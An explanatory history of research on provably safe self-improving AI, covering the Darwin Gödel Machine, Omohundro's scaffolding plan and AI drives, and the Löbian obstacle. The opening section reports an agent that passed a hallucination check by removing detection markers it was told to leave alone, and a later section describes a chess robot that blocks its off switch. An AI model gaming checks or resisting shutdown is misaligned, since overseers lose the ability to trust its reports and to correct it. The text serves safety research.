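A new agent can enter the archive without scoring higher than its parent. The best agent's lineage included two drops in score, which a rule requiring improvement at every step would have prevented.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system's changes included more precise editing tools and a way of making several attempts and choosing the best. The system did better than a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, and better than one that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. The improvements also carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,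 raising the score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

The system could not change its language model or the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and monitored the changes. Some later systems, such as Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a measure covering an agent's whole line of descendants. This measure is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which compares entire futures and not just present scores.

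In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its language model, which sometimes made up results from tools it had not used. Their scoring program detected the fault by checking for special markers in the agent's records. One agent earned a perfect score after two rewrites without fixing the fault. It removed the code that produced the markers, although it had been told not to change them. Requiring a proof would not have prevented this if the utility function had been the same score, because a Gödel machine could have proved that removing the markers raised its utility, and then removed them.

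## Omohundro's plan to build up from small proven-safe systems, 2008–2015

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had begun proving properties of programs in the 1970s, proposed that people prove a first, very restricted AI safe, then use it to help them design a slightly freer one and prove that safe too. A Gödel machine, by contrast, has to prove that its own replacement is an improvement. Omohundro's plan was a response to a danger he had described in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and gather resources unless its designers prevent it.

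### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

In a set of slides, Omohundro imagines a chess-playing robot whose utility is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. If it expects to beat 100 more opponents, each rated 1,500, staying on is worth 150,000 points and being switched off is worth nothing. If blocking the off switch takes as long as two games, the robot gives up only about 3,000 points by doing so, so it blocks the switch even though nobody gave it a goal of staying on. By the same reasoning, it seeks more hardware, copies of itself and better algorithms, and it resists anyone who wants it to play checkers instead.

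The slides present these tendencies as theorems about rational agents. The theorems assume that the agent's mind is separate from its environment, that its utility depends only on the environment, that changing itself lowers its utility, and that its actions work but have a downside. The result about shutdown also needs an assumption about what the agent values. If the robot earned 200,000 points for leaving its off switch in working order, it would leave the switch alone.

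No real machine is perfectly rational. With ten possible observations and ten possible actions at each step, an agent planning ten steps ahead faces 10²⁰ possible histories. Omohundro accepted this, but pointed out that people build AI systems for a purpose. Developers who choose the most effective system they can afford will get closer to perfect rationality as computing becomes cheaper, at least in complicated environments. In simple ones, extra computation soon costs more than it is worth.

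### From restricted systems to freer ones

Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compares his plan to building a stone arch. A finished arch is stable but a half-built one falls down, so ancient builders held the stones up with a wooden form and removed it at the end. The restricted systems would serve the same purpose as the wooden form.

The first of them would run on ordinary hardware. In the slides and in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), Omohundro lists what their designers should prove:

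- The program runs only on specified hardware.
- It uses only specified resources.
- It reliably shuts down under specified conditions.
- It improves itself only in specified ways.
- Any computation it starts obeys the same rules.

Without the last property, the program could start a second program that had no limits. As a fallback, the system would switch itself off whenever some condition in its surroundings went outside a narrow range. None of these properties requires a definition of harm. An engineer can specify exactly that a program must never use more than 8 gigabytes of memory, and such a limit restricts the chess robot as well as any other.

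The slides call the first systems S₁. Researchers would use them to design hardware that is easier to model, and then to design S₂, which would have fewer restrictions and stronger guarantees. S₂ would help design S₃, and so on. S₁ would also help work out what people value, how to govern AI, and how to detect dangerous systems, preferably before anyone deploys them. Omohundro recognized that detecting them seemed to call for pervasive surveillance. He hoped AI could limit the surveillance to precisely defined dangerous behaviour and provably keep everything else private.

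In this plan, a system's creator proves that the system is safe before anyone switches it on. People need not trust S₁ when it writes a proof about S₂, because they can check the proof with a small program. But the checker can confirm only that S₂ meets its specification. S₁ also helps write that specification when it models human values, and a proof checker cannot verify that the model is right. An error in the model could pass from S₁ to S₂ to S₃, with a valid proof at every stage.

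S₁ also has to be limited enough for people to specify its behaviour completely, yet capable enough to help design laws and institutions for its successors. Omohundro's account of the stages does not explain how one system could be both.

### Why Omohundro wanted more than a proof

Designers can in principle impose proven limits on a system whatever its utility function. Omohundro warned against relying on this, because a system with a reason to break its limits would look for situations in which the model behind the proof is wrong. Suppose designers prove that the chess robot stops within a second of someone pressing a button, assuming the button's cable is plugged in. The robot could keep playing by persuading somebody to unplug the cable. Omohundro's own example was research showing that one virtual machine could extract a decryption key from a supposedly separate one on the same computer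 by studying traces in the processor's instruction cache.

Omohundro wanted utility functions that would make systems "want" to obey their constraints, but he did not think this was sufficient without a proof. The system might fail to find actions that comply. It might also understand the world differently from its designers, so that a rule about "resources" covered the wrong things. A proof from outside avoids this second problem because it uses the designers' own model. The two safeguards are not independent, though, since a mistake in the utility function may give the system a reason to look for mistakes in the designers' model.

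Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, challenged scientists to develop systems with human-friendly values that the systems would "provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement". They relied on values alone and considered it misguided to limit the harm from AI by constraining its behaviour. Provable retention of values is close to the invariant that Yudkowsky asked for in 2004, and it is just as hard to state formally.

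### Physical systems and probability

Omohundro thought that designers could constrain a purely digital system exactly, but a physical one only with some probability. For instance, a cosmic ray may flip a bit of memory. Engineers can reduce such risks by duplicating parts. The Univac I, an early computer, did every calculation in two units and compared the results. If each unit made one error in a million calculations, and the errors were independent, both would go wrong on the same calculation only once in a trillion.

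If heat can disturb both units at once, joint errors become much more common, and an AI that could benefit from them might find a way to heat the machine. Omohundro noted more generally that a hostile system would try to push physical probabilities away from their normal values. Anyone who relies on a bound measured under normal conditions is therefore assuming that the system will not try to break it, which is part of what the designers wanted to establish.

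The tools that build a program can also undermine a proof about it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the UNIX operating system, described a compiler that would secretly put a back door into UNIX and copy the trick into new versions of itself. The source code of both programs would look clean, so a proof about it would not rule out the back door. In response, Omohundro proposed proving every layer of the system, starting from a proof checker short enough for people to check directly.

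### The missing specification

By 2015 Omohundro was describing proof as the only approach that appeared to be available. *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015) says that people need a very convincing argument that an advanced AI is safe before they deploy it, and that a rigorously correct argument is a mathematical proof. Omohundro wrote that an AI that had learned human morality through reinforcement learning might be safe, but he found it hard to see how anyone could become sure enough to use it responsibly.

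This requires something that Omohundro's own plan could not supply, since no proof can establish that the hardware behaves as the model does. The argument that a deployed machine is safe must therefore also include evidence, and someone has to decide how much is enough.

In the same article, Omohundro named exact properties for the early systems but said that safety is harder to specify for systems that engage directly with the world. He promised to present approaches to this "at a later time". Most of the benefit and most of the danger lie in those later systems. For example, the designers of a delivery robot can easily specify that it never moves faster than walking pace, but a slow robot can still block an ambulance. To rule out that harm and others like it, they would need a definition of harm and a model of how the robot's movements affect everyone nearby.

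### What proof cost

Even where the specification was clear, writing the proof took a lot of work. The standard example is seL4, a verified operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. At the same rate, a million-line program would take 2,300 person-years.

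The seL4 team could show that its kernel's code does what the specification says for every input. The project still cautions that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture. A kernel is also only one layer of a computer, and Omohundro wanted precise foundations for hardware, software, operating systems and networks. Companies paid for parts of this work when mistakes were expensive enough. Intel, for example, began formally verifying its hardware after a division error in its Pentium chip cost it $475 million.

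### The plan returns in 2023

Omohundro had expected AI to help with the proofs, and by 2023 language models made that look realistic. That year, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro expanded the plan into a proposal for the world's whole infrastructure in *Provably safe systems* (2023). The paper relies on proof-carrying code, which means programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. Special hardware would run a program only after checking its proof. If terrorists tried to make a virus with an AI's help, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating.

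Checking such proofs is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro cited a 300-line Python program that can check a large library of mathematics. Finding proofs is hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If a proof were a string of 40 zeros and ones, there would be about a trillion candidates. If a language model could divide the task into two independent parts of 20 symbols each, there would be only about two million to try. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at making such divisions. People would still decide on the specification, with help from AI.

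They also argued that this was probably the only approach that could guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They concluded that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. This holds for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely, but axioms about the world are incomplete. Suppose the designers of the water heater know only that its sensor errs by at most 3 degrees. They cannot prove that the water stays below 78, because a 3-degree error could let it get close to 80. If the actual sensor never errs by more than 1 degree, the water stays below 78 anyway. The designers lack the information to prove this, but there is no weakness for an AI to exploit.

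Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody has proofs of this kind for any machine in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this ruled out only bugs in the code, not a broken transistor or a failed landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson also thought that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, scientists were near the limit of what they could do when they simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. A customer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer would also still have to check that the machine on the bench matched the one described in the proof.

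The argument about simulation is weaker against narrower specifications. A synthesizer that refuses to make anything on a list of known pathogens needs to compare sequences, not model the body, though it would not stop a new pathogen. Omohundro had also claimed less about physical failures than the word "provable" suggests. He wrote in 2013 that bounds on their probability were the best anyone should hope for. The 2023 paper also lists how to bound errors in physical models as an open problem. But it says that suitable hardware would make violations "provably physically impossible", and Dickson's objections do apply to that claim.

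The British agency ARIA set out a related programme in November 2023. In August 2026, it moved *Mathematics for Safe AI* into another research area, Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says the programme's founding beliefs still hold, its remit continues in full, and the change affected no active funding.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

The forecast about the effort proofs would take has been largely accurate. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic used Claude to write about 180 million lines of proof in its work on 123 open-source libraries. That is about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, although each new proof establishes much less about its program.

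To save effort on writing specifications, the team started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted these tests into formal specifications that rule out crashes. While proving that the code met them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including ones that let data overflow the memory set aside for it. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so they would also catch a crash introduced by the compiler. A back door like Thompson's could still pass, because it need not cause a crash.

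"Does not crash" means nearly the same thing for every library, so nobody had to decide what each one was for. Claude also proved that a compression algorithm in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. Omohundro's later systems would need specifications of harm and benefit, and no such standard exists for those. Anthropic's result greatly reduces the effort of the derivation, but the designers still have to write the specification and show that the model fits the world.

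AI is less dependable at writing specifications, partly because errors are harder to catch. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model can write nonsense in a proof without harm, because the checker rejects it and the model can try again. The checker doesn't protect against a bad specification in this way. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI tool had to formalize the false algebra step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The proof language accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. The company Succinct, in *An Experiment in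 Formal Verification with Claude*, likewise found the definitions that people had to check harder to write than the proofs.

### Turning neural networks into programs

The 2023 plan also depends on replacing neural networks. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of networks directly, but Tegmark and Omohundro considered the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. They hoped that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, would make it possible to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary, verifiable code. They believed networks are powerful because they learn well, so an extracted program could replace one without losing performance. They expected AI to automate the extraction and described progress in mechanistic interpretability as remarkable.

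Three years later, two leading groups have turned to other work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the Google DeepMind team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need other ways to monitor them. The team also has to investigate cases where models have misbehaved.

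These decisions do not show that extraction is impossible, and more capable AI may yet make it practical. But a monitor can be useful when researchers understand only part of a network, while a program that replaces the network has to do everything people want from the network. Researchers might be able to verify a program extracted from only the parts they understood, but it would lack the network's other abilities.

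## Why a proof-based agent cannot simply trust its successor: the Löbian obstacle, 2012–2013

A Gödel machine has to approve its own replacement, which may later have to approve another. In a June 2013 draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot, in general, prove that it is safe to build a successor that reasons from the same axioms, even if the successor is an exact copy. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

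Researchers refined the work at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

### Theories, proofs and soundness

A formal theory is a list of axioms with exact rules for deriving further statements. It "proves" a statement if the statement can be derived from the axioms in a finite number of steps. One standard theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers.

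A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger, because a consistent theory can still have a false axiom, for example about the hardware.

Theories like PA can also express facts about proofs. Kurt Gödel coded every formula and proof as a number, which turns "this theory contains a proof of φ" into a statement of arithmetic. For a theory T, logicians write that statement as □φ. The formula □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". If T could prove this formula for every φ, it would in effect prove its own soundness.

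### A parent and its offspring

Suppose a program controls a water heater, and its goal G is that the water always stays below 78 degrees. The program may take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. One possible action is to hand control to a new program, its offspring, which searches for proofs faster but uses the same theory and follows the same rule. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also permit actions that provably change nothing, so an agent that finds no useful proof can stay idle.)

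Before handing over, the parent has to prove that whatever the offspring does will lead to G. Let b stand for any action that the offspring might take. The natural argument has three lines:

1. If the offspring takes b, then T proves that b leads to G. The parent can establish this by reading the offspring's code.
2. If T proves that b leads to G, then b does lead to G.
3. Therefore, if the offspring takes b, the result is G.

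People who believe T's axioms will accept line 2, but the parent has to prove it in T. Line 2 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is the statement that b leads to G. By Löb's theorem, T can prove such a formula only if it proves φ. The parent can therefore trust the offspring about an action only when it could prove for itself that the action leads to G.

The parent doesn't have this problem with its own actions, because it acts on proofs it has already found. A proof that b leads to G lets it conclude that b leads to G without a general belief that its proofs are reliable. It needs that belief only when it has to approve proofs nobody has found yet.

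A proof-based agent could avoid the Löbian obstacle by working out in advance every action its successor might take and proving each one safe. But then it would have to do all the successor's thinking, and there would be little point in building a better reasoner. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopted what they called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

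The mathematician Nik Weaver restated the difficulty later in 2013 in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. Before a machine rewrites itself, it needs a guarantee that any theorem it proves afterwards will be true. Weaver pointed out that it cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system therefore cannot trust its own proofs of a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

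The proof relies on three facts, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. They hold for PA and for any sound theory that extends it with a list of axioms a computer can recognize:

- Necessitation: if T proves a statement, then T also proves that the statement has a proof. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and T can do arithmetic.
- Axiom K: T proves that if "φ implies ψ" has a proof and φ has a proof, then ψ has one too. Joining the two proofs and adding one line gives a proof of ψ.
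- Axiom 4: T proves that if φ has a proof, then the statement "φ has a proof" also has a proof. This is necessitation again, but now as a theorem of T.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, Gödel's methods give a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. L means "if this sentence has a proof, then φ".

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

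1. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). Line 1 has a proof, so necessitation gives line 2.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). This follows from line 2 by axiom K.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). Axiom K again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □L → □□L. This is axiom 4.
6. □L → □φ. By line 5, □L brings □□L with it, and line 4 then gives □φ.
7. □L → φ. Line 6 gives □φ, and the assumption turns □φ into φ.
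8. L. Line 7 is exactly what L means, so the other half of the definition gives L.
9. □L. Line 8 has a proof, so necessitation applies.
10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The argument uses the assumption only at line 7 and works for any φ. For example, let φ be the statement that running the heater at full power all day leads to G. If T proved that its own proofs of φ were reliable, it would also prove φ, and the program would turn the heater up. So designers cannot solve the problem by adding the axiom "everything this theory proves, including with this axiom, is true". The new theory would prove every statement, and the agent's rule would permit every action.

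If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the formula □φ → φ is equivalent to the statement that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's result that a theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same three conditions and become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences like L. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on one of these logics.

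### Each generation needs a weaker theory

The parent can trust an offspring that uses a weaker theory. The stronger theory T+1 consists of T plus the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ, including statements about an arbitrary number n. T+1 proves that T is sound but not that T+1 is sound, so it avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem. Adding the same kind of axiom about T+1 gives T+2, and so on.

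A parent that uses T+2 can build an offspring that uses T+1, which can build one that uses T, so each generation has to give up a level. A program that starts at T+1000 reaches T after a thousand rewrites, and its next successor would have to use a theory weaker than T.

Starting from an infinite level only postpones the choice of a finite one. The theory T+ω combines T+1, T+2 and so on. A parent that uses T+ω can trust an offspring at any finite level, but it has to pick one. If it picks level one million, the line reaches T after a million more steps. There are higher infinite levels, indexed by larger ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

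Alternating between two theories, A and B, that each prove the other consistent does not avoid the obstacle. One reader suggested this in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, and another explained why it fails. If A proves that B is consistent, and B proves that A is consistent, then A can use B's proof to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's result, A must then be inconsistent.

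The descent also reduces mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a hydra is a branching tree and a player cuts off one head at a time. Unless the head grew straight from the root, the hydra grows extra copies of the damaged branch, with more copies each round. The hydra may become enormous, but it always dies, whatever order the player chooses. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, such as 5 or 5,000, but not for all heights at once. It can prove that a PA proof exists for every height. PA+1 has the axiom that whatever PA proves is true, so it can conclude that every hydra dies.

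A safety program for the heater might play the hydra game to the end and then cut the power. A parent that uses PA+1 can prove that the program will eventually cut the power, whichever hydra it starts with. Its offspring, which uses PA, cannot prove this and has to reject the program.

No sensible engineer would write such a program, and an engineer who started at T+10¹⁰⁰ would never run out of levels in practice. The descent therefore seems to matter less as a practical limit than as a sign that the straightforward formalism is wrong, since a reasonable agent should not have to adopt a slightly weaker proof system each time it replaces itself. In the paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave technical constructions that stop the descent, but said these only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

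### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed

Yudkowsky did not present the proof-searching agent as a design for an AI, and wrote in the announcement that the paper's content was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He and Herreshoff used first-order logic, the standard language for theories like PA, because it came with well-understood tools for reasoning about proofs, though the announcement describes it as a poor fit for almost any environment outside a computer chip.

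Yudkowsky defended the approach by comparing it with computer chess. He argued that someone who could not describe a method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power would be too confused about chess to build a practical program, even though that method is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. He thought the same might be true of stable self-modification, though he admitted that nobody could be certain.

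In the comments he also denied that the obstacle would prevent people from building AI, or that it was the main danger. He did expect problems with self-reference in general to be dangerous, because they could make an AI's goals unstable as it rewrote itself. The obstacle was useful because it was one such problem that researchers could state exactly. MIRI later made a similar point in reply to a review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, saying that the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more closely than humans do.

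The paper left two harder problems open, one of which concerns agents that reason with probabilities. A valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, so a parent can safely accept one from a source it does not trust. But new facts can change what probabilistic evidence supports. A report that a valve closed 99 times out of 100 makes the valve look safe, until the agent learns that the single failure came at high pressure and that the pressure is high now. An untrusted adviser could therefore make a bad action look good by choosing which facts to mention. Yudkowsky said that for this reason his separation between a part that suggests actions and a part that verifies them would not carry over to agents that maximize expected utility.

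The other open problem concerns agents with limited computing power, which usually can't find the best possible action. If such an agent instead accepts any action that scores above some threshold, it may approve a successor that barely passes when it could easily have found a far better one.

Progress on probabilistic agents was slow. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind.

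### People manage without such proofs

Nick Beckstead objected in the comments that evolution and culture had produced people who improve their own thinking without running into Löb's theorem. People adopt new mental habits, for example, and upgrade the computers they rely on for weather forecasts. Beckstead expected the developers of advanced AI to get past the problem in the ordinary course of their work too. He asked for a realistic case in which an AI would fail because nobody had done this research.

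Yudkowsky answered that people do not make billions of changes to themselves in a row, so their success does not show that human-quality reasoning is reliable enough for an AI that makes that many. People also cannot edit their own brains at the level of individual circuits. He thought that if they could read their own source code, they would be baffled by it, since nobody knows exactly which circumstances lead a person to believe something. The obstacle appears in formal agents because their rules for forming beliefs are explicit.

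Benja Fallenstein, a Bristol University researcher who had attended two MIRI workshops, took a similar view in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). She agreed that evolution had to make people able to plan and to predict their own behaviour, but not with extremely high reliability.

These replies show that human experience does not settle the matter. They give weaker support for the claim that an AI would need formal proofs, because they depend on small risks adding up over a great many rewrites. An AI that people revised a few dozen times might do well enough with ordinary reasoning and tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the obstacle because it relies on tests rather than proofs.

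Paul Christiano, who had worked on the problem at the November workshop, defended the research differently. Beckstead's argument, he said, would also have discouraged the early logicians, since people could reason well before anyone had formalized logic. Beckstead rejected the comparison because he claimed only that AI developers would overcome the obstacle somehow, which did not imply that formal logic was useless. Christiano agreed that nobody expected a disaster merely because an AI could not get past Löb's theorem. He worried that people might build powerful systems by trial and error before they had a good theory of how such systems reason about themselves.

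The decision theorist Wei Dai doubted that the problem had much to do with self-modification. Suppose a proof-based agent never rewrites itself but will later have the power to blow up the Earth. It can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that it will one day "prove" that blowing up the Earth is best. It may therefore be unable to decide that staying on is better than shutting down now. Christiano's typical example was an agent offered $10 to destroy itself. Wei Dai thought the problem suggested that agents should not base their decisions purely on proofs. Christiano replied that probabilities weaken the impossibility results, but that nobody had yet shown that an agent using them could trust itself.

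Wei Dai also pointed out that if an AI cannot plan at all without solving the problem, publishing solutions may help people build powerful AI rather than make it safe. Fallenstein thought the risk was worth taking, because a careless project might build an AI that plans about as well as people do, and that AI might then solve the problem itself. It could then preserve its goals through any number of rewrites, but they would be whatever goals it had by that time.

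### One model out of many

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, asked why anyone should expect to learn much about the AI that people would eventually build by studying a chain of theorem-proving agents. He wrote that one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions based on which evaluations win more games. Each model would lead to different safety measures. He argued that if there were something like 10¹⁰ equally plausible models, the chance that work on any one of them would be relevant was tiny.

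Yudkowsky replied that ideas carry over from one model to another, so a wrong model can still be useful, unlike a wrong guess at a password. If Sinick's argument were right, he said, it would also show that 60 years of work on AI had produced nothing useful, because every program is different. He would have welcomed a paper on an economy that builds another economy while keeping a fixed set of prices for the things that people value for their own sake. He thought even a list of important properties that his own model lacked would have been worth the effort.

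Sinick did not think this answered him. The designers of the first bridges faced trillions of combinations of materials and shapes, and they narrowed these down by experiment, for example by learning that some material was too weak for any design. He expected AI to develop in the same way, and thought safety research would become much easier once people could see what the first advanced systems looked like. His best guess was that these systems would consist of many interacting specialized modules and have no mathematically defined utility function.

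Today's neural networks do not have many separate hand-built modules, but Sinick was right about the utility function. That makes it hard to apply the paper's theorems directly to these networks. Yudkowsky's claim that ideas can carry over may still hold, but he gave no way to tell in advance which ones would.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, took a position between the two. He found MIRI's model of advanced AI mostly reasonable, but he thought it separated self-modification too sharply from ordinary learning, which also changes how a system behaves. He doubted that an AI would need to prove its changes safe, or be able to, and he expected other AI research to solve most of these problems along the way. He still thought it reasonable for MIRI to continue, because he was not confident in his own intuitions and believed a field makes progress when researchers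 with different intuitions pursue different programmes.

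## Attempts to restore self-trust, 2013–2025

Over the following years, MIRI's researchers and their collaborators kept looking for ways that an agent could trust its successors without doing all their thinking in advance. Fallenstein and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, called this problem Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds smarter than one's own. Some attempts kept formal proofs but changed the underlying theories, while others replaced proof with probability.

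### Chains of theories that never run out

In the simplest scheme, a parent that uses the theory T+2 can trust an offspring that uses T+1, but the levels soon run out. The 2013 tiling paper and related notes by Fallenstein describe two ways to avoid this.

One is an endless sequence of theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, in which each theory proves that the next is consistent. Number all the possible proofs in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. The theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic (PA) and one more axiom: if proof number x is the first to derive a contradiction in set theory, then PA+(x − n) is consistent. Mathematicians believe that set theory has no contradictions. If so, there is no such x, and the axiom is true but empty. Tₙ cannot prove this, however, so its proof that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent has to cover both cases:

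- If x does not exist, set theory is consistent. Set theory proves every axiom of Tₙ₊₁, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent too.
- If x exists, PA+(x − n) is consistent by the axiom. That theory proves the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁, which only concerns the weaker PA+(x − n − 1), so Tₙ₊₁ is again consistent.

An agent that uses T₅ can therefore accept a successor that uses T₆, and each successor can accept the next without end. Consistency is enough for a goal such as keeping the water below 78 degrees. If a theory proved an action safe and the water then reached 78 in the model, a finite calculation would show this, so the theory would contradict itself. But the trust depends, strangely, on what would follow if set theory had a contradiction, which has nothing to do with heaters or successors.

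The other device, parametric polymorphism, treats the strength of the theory as an unknown number k. Under a simplified rule, the heater would accept a successor only if T proves that, for every k, if T+k is consistent, then the successor and its descendants keep the water below 78 through k more replacements.

A program that follows this rule meets the rule's own condition, provided its control of the heater is safe. Suppose T+(k+1) is consistent. This theory proves that T+k is consistent, so it also proves that any successor the program accepts is safe for k replacements. The successor must then be safe for that many replacements, because a consistent theory cannot prove something that a finite calculation would refute. The program's own replacement adds one, so the line is safe for k+1 replacements. T can prove each step of this argument, so every generation can use the same theory.

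The rule suits goals that forbid something, but it can fail when the goal is to do something eventually, such as drain the tank. A program could leave the job to its successor, which could leave it to the next one, and so on. Nothing forbidden happens in the first k replacements, whatever k is, but the tank is never drained. MIRI researchers studied a version of this problem as the "procrastination paradox".

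### Probabilities about probabilities

A few months before the tiling paper, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had drafted *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent theory as strong as PA cannot define truth for its own sentences. Such a theory would otherwise contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result in probabilistic logic as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

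The paper considers a function P that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about P. Ideally, P would give probability 1 to every true sentence about its own values and probability 0 to every false one, but the sentence L, "P gives this sentence a probability below one half", makes this impossible. If P(L) were below one half, L would be true, so P(L) would have to be 1. If P(L) were one half or more, L would be false, so P(L) would have to be 0.

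Christiano and his co-authors asked for slightly less. Their reflection principle covers every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

P only has to assign probability 1 to the value lying strictly inside the interval. This still rules out P(L) = 0.4, because P would then assign probability 1 to the value lying between 0.3 and 0.45, and so to L. It rules out 0.6 in the same way. But if P(L) is exactly 0.5, every interval that contains the value extends to both sides of it. P assigns probability 1 to the value lying between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower interval around 0.5, but it can still assign probability one half to the value being below 0.5, and so to L, without contradiction. This leaves P with an uncertainty about its own probabilities that is smaller than any positive fraction.

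The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem. Each coherent assignment of probabilities P has a collection, made up of all the coherent assignments that are certain of the true interval statements about P. The reflection principle requires P to belong to its own collection, and the theorem shows that at least one P does. A simpler fact of the same kind is that an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal, which shows that a crossing exists without locating it.

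No algorithm can compute P. A coherent P gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every sentence that PA refutes, so a program that calculated P even roughly could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. Logicians had long known that no program can do this. An agent that reasons with P is therefore an ideal that no computer can run, however fast.

### A reflection principle in a working theorem prover

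Fallenstein and Kumar returned to proofs in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), working with HOL4, an existing program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Ramana Kumar, of the University of Cambridge, and other collaborators had already defined inside HOL4 what it means for HOL to prove something (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). They had also proved this "inner" HOL sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true in every model of its axioms.

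A proof in inner HOL is about symbols. Fallenstein and Kumar had to show that these symbols mean the same thing in the "outer" HOL that people use before they could conclude anything there from such a proof. They wrote about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script, to build a suitable model for each statement a user supplies. For almost any statement φ, even a false one, HOL4 then proves a theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

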